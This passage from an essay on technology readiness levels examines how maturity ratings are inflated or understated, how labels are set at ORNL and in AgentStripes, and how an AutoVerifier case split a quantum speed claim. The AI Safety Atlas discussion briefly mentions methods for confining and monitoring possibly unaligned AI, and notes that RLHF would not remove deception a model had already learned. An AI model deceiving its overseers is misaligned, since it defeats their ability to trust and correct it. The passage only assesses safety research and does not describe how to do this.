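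According to *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), NASA's guidance allows a component to be rated level 9 only if an identical unit has worked in an identical configuration and environment. Yet someone interviewed at NASA for the paper was still considering whether one new, immature part should lower the level of a whole vehicle. If NASA finds this hard to judge, a team that updates its verifier every week should not expect customers to work out from an undated "TRL 9" whether the rating still applies.

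### Incentives to inflate and to under-rate

Many suppliers need a particular level to win a contract. In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016), 75 of 167 respondents (45%) gave customers' requirements as a reason for using TRLs. Popovich notes that large customers often require every component to be at level 6 by the preliminary design review, and that "anything six or above generally avoids scrutiny". A developer at level 5 therefore has an incentive to claim level 6, both to qualify for the contract and to attract fewer questions.

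The person who knows a technology best often has a stake in it. An engineering manager at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that whoever favours a technology will "interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". Optimism, competition for resources and money already spent can all raise the reported level without any intention to deceive.

Research funding can encourage developers to understate a level. Some programmes, including the EU's Horizon 2020, have used levels to decide which projects are eligible, and a funder of early research has little reason to pay for work that is already finished. Popovich says that the definitions leave room for interpretation, so levels in funding requests can be too low and those in sales material too high, but gives no figures on how often either happens. A reader can compare a developer's brochure with a grant application from the same month. If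 the levels differ for the same scope, at least one is wrong, but both may be correct if the application concerns a new use, such as a different kind of network.

An open exception process reduces the pressure to inflate a reported level. At BP, a project that wants to proceed with an immature technology needs a report signed by 15 people, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. Browne and Bailey would let a military AI system deploy in an urgent case with one criterion only partly met, if people know about the shortfall and take steps to reduce the risk. Fifteen signatures may be excessive for a small verifier, but it is still sound to keep the reported level at 5 and have a named person accept the risk of using the tool anyway.

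### Maturity labels at Oak Ridge and in the AI Safety Atlas

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government research centre, uses words instead of numbers in ASPECT, its scheme for describing software. ORNL's *Maturity* defines six labels.

| Label | TRL |
|---|---|
| Unvalidated | None |
| Discovery | 0–1 |
| Concept | 2–3 |
| Development | 4–5 |
| Prototype | 6–8 |
| Proven | 9 |

"Unvalidated" is the most useful label, because it lets a team publish software without guessing at a level. But it covers both software that nobody has assessed and software without enough evidence, and a buyer would want to know which applies. The wide bands also hide important steps. "Prototype" ranges from a test in a relevant environment to a finished, qualified system, so an assurance tool could go from its first full-scale trials to qualification without changing its label.

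The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, is even vaguer. An early version of its chapter *AGI Safety* states that most of the solutions it discusses have "very low" TRLs. These include methods for aligning AI systems with human goals, for confining and monitoring systems that may not be aligned, and for making their reasoning readable.

That warning to students was fair, but nobody can check it because the chapter gives no level for any particular method. One of the methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A single level for this method would be misleading, because its level depends on the purpose. Developers have used it in widely deployed chatbots, so it could be at level 9 for making a chatbot more helpful. But the chapter argues that it would not remove deception a model had already learned,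 so its level for that purpose would be very low.

### AutoVerifier and the quantum speed claim

*AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example of rating two claims separately. It describes a system that uses language models to check a technical paper against its own data and other sources. Du, Dinh and colleagues tried the system on a 2025 Kipu Quantum paper, which claimed that the company's optimisation algorithm ran faster on an IBM quantum computer than ordinary solvers did on ordinary computers.

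AutoVerifier assigned the technology TRL 4–5 because the algorithm ran on real quantum hardware, which even its critics accepted. But the speed advantage failed every independent evaluation that AutoVerifier found.

The paper contained several of the overstatements in the table above. Its abstract promised an advantage of "several orders of magnitude", a forecast with no supporting data. It reported a speed-up of up to 80 times, but the median was about 5 to 7. It described the problems as industrial in scale, although all were synthetic.

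The reported quantum run times of 0.2 to 2.2 seconds also left out about 2 seconds spent translating the program for the hardware. Including that step would nearly double the longest run and make the shortest one eleven times as long. D-Wave, a competitor, then replaced the quantum step with a simple non-quantum calculation and got solutions of similar quality. In March 2026, Kipu acknowledged in its own benchmark that non-quantum solvers could match or beat its method.

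Du and colleagues were right to separate the claims, but giving the whole technology one TRL combines them again. A rater could argue for more than level 5 on the claim that the algorithm runs, because Kipu already sells it through IBM's catalogue. Even level 3 would be hard to defend for the claim that it runs faster, because that level requires experiments that support the critical function. Du and colleagues also overstate their result when they conclude that such systems can "reliably evaluate" new technologies, since they present one case in a field where nobody on the team had expertise.

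### Published ladders with unmet gates

Hardly any AI safety or verification projects seem to publish a readiness scale that marks the requirements they have not met. The closest example is *AgentStripes* (2026), a seven-level maturity scale for AI agents. Each rating applies to one fixed release, and the assessor gives no credit for a capability that the evidence doesn't show. The third level requires a demonstration of every safety behaviour, the fifth requires stronger, reproducible evidence, and the seventh requires tests by people independent of both the developer and the assessor. The scale also specifies the step needed to reach the next level, so readers of a sixth-level rating can see that independent safety tests are still missing.

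An assurance tool's developers could easily copy the column of next steps from AgentStripes. AgentStripes is not a TRL scale, though, and a high score wouldn't show that an agent had worked in real operation.

Some projects do something similar for reproduction alone. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026), which studies how language models learn skills, lists four levels of reproduction. At the first, the researchers regenerate every table and statistic from stored evidence each time they build the paper, which checks the analysis but not the measurements. The second and third levels need private files. The fourth is a full replication from public material, which they have tried only in a small run. They report that no independent party has rerun the procedure. This unusually clear account makes it hard to mistake the automatic first level for a repeat of the experiment.

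*A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026) concerns test cases for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. It states that the developers' own clean run does not settle whether the results can be independently reproduced, and it names two further steps that an outside team could start now. The first is a rerun by someone who did not write the test harness. The second, which would be a stronger check, is for an outsider to rewrite the code that connects each cryptographic library to the tests, because the existing code may misread the standard in the same way throughout.

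### What practitioners find difficult

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 difficulties with TRLs. Tomaschek and colleagues then asked users to rank them. Each of the 113 people who completed the ranking saw 15 sets of five difficulties and chose the most and least critical in each set. A difficulty appeared five times, so its score could range from −5 to 5.

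| Difficulty | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Levels ignore how components work together | 1.83 |
| Levels ignore the maturity of interfaces | 1.47 |
| Rules are unclear after a change of component or environment | 1.30 |
| No measure covers the whole system | 0.88 |
| Assessments are subjective | 0.15 |
| No good way exists to display the levels | −2.67 |

The sample may partly explain this order. About three-quarters of the original 167 respondents belonged to a professional body for systems engineers, whose job is to make components work together. Opinions on subjectivity varied widely, so its middling score doesn't mean that most people rated it a moderate problem. As an example of this subjectivity, one reviewer at the aircraft maker Bombardier might ask for a physical test while another would accept a simulation.

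For assurance tools, written gates address much of the subjectivity, and treating each connection as a part addresses some of the integration problem. The third difficulty is probably worse for software than for aircraft because software changes more often.

The interviews also produced a good objection to the minimum rule. A BP manager described a blowout preventer, a safety device for oil wells, that was rated level 3 because its new valves were at level 3. The rating alarmed management, although a test in a pressure chamber could have quickly raised the valves to level 5. The rating was still correct, since the valves were untested. But management lacked the name of the part that set the level and an estimate of the work needed to raise it. Both fit in the form's entry for untested gates.

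### Calculating a system's readiness

Some engineers want a calculation instead of the minimum rule. Brian Sauser and colleagues devised the System Readiness Level, which combines the TRLs of a system's parts with separate levels for the connections between them. Several major defence programmes adopted it.

Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objects that both inputs to the system readiness level are ranks, so multiplying them gives no meaningful quantity. Suppose one part is at level 9 and its connection at level 4, while another part and its connection are both at level 6. Both pairs multiply to 36, but nothing in either scale implies that they are equally mature. The first part has succeeded in real operation, but its connection has been tested only in a laboratory. The second part is a prototype whose connection has worked in a relevant environment.

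Taking the lowest level is safer than the calculation because it uses only the order of the levels. The useful part of Sauser's idea is that it accounts for connections between parts, which a plain list of TRLs omits. A report can do this without multiplication by listing the connections beside the parts. Popovich defends the calculation as more deterministic than judgement, but a meaningless formula also gives the same answer every time. John Deere's engineers tried the method and abandoned it when, in their words, "the math" didn't work.

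### Whether maturity predicts cost and delay

Careful reporting is worthwhile only if levels carry useful information. The best-known evidence comes from GAO's 1999 study, and GAO's later guide highlights four products.

| Product | TRLs at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
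| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Both late products were weapons and both on-time products came from commercial firms, so they differed in much more than the maturity of their technology. GAO notes that changes to scope, funding and pace also hurt the Comanche program.

Olechowski and colleagues cite some support from a larger sample, a study of 62 US defence programmes. Programmes that began system development at level 7 or higher finished almost on time and on budget. In the rest, development costs grew by 32% on average and schedules slipped by 20 months.

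Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, examined 32 weapon systems and found that maturity at the start was related to both delay and cost growth. Their curves had R² values (the share of variation explained) of about 0.99 up to the design review. But they had grouped the systems by maturity, which usually removes most of the variation between individual programmes, so a manager could not predict one programme's delay nearly as well.

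*The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015), however, found that following GAO's guidance on technology maturity affected delays but not costs. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both. Katz's dissertation of the same title found no good evidence that following the Department of Defense's own guidance affected delays or costs. GAO recommends roughly level 7, while the department's legal threshold corresponds to level 6, so the demonstration in an operational environment that level 7 adds may matter, though the two sets of guidance differ in other ways.

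None of these studies assigned programmes to high or low maturity at random. A well-run programme may both mature its technology early and keep to its schedule, so raising the level alone may achieve less than the figures suggest. Olechowski and colleagues also cite research that found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and a programme's performance. Assessments may still be useful, but this finding gives little reason to expect the review itself to improve performance.

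No comparable study appears to exist for AI systems or assurance tools. The weapons results are a poor substitute, because someone relying on a verifier cares more about missed violations than about whether its developers kept to their budget. SV-COMP, the annual contest for program verifiers, would be an easy place to start. Researchers could rate each entrant's readiness from its documentation before the contest, then check whether the higher-rated tools missed fewer violations on that year's new tasks.
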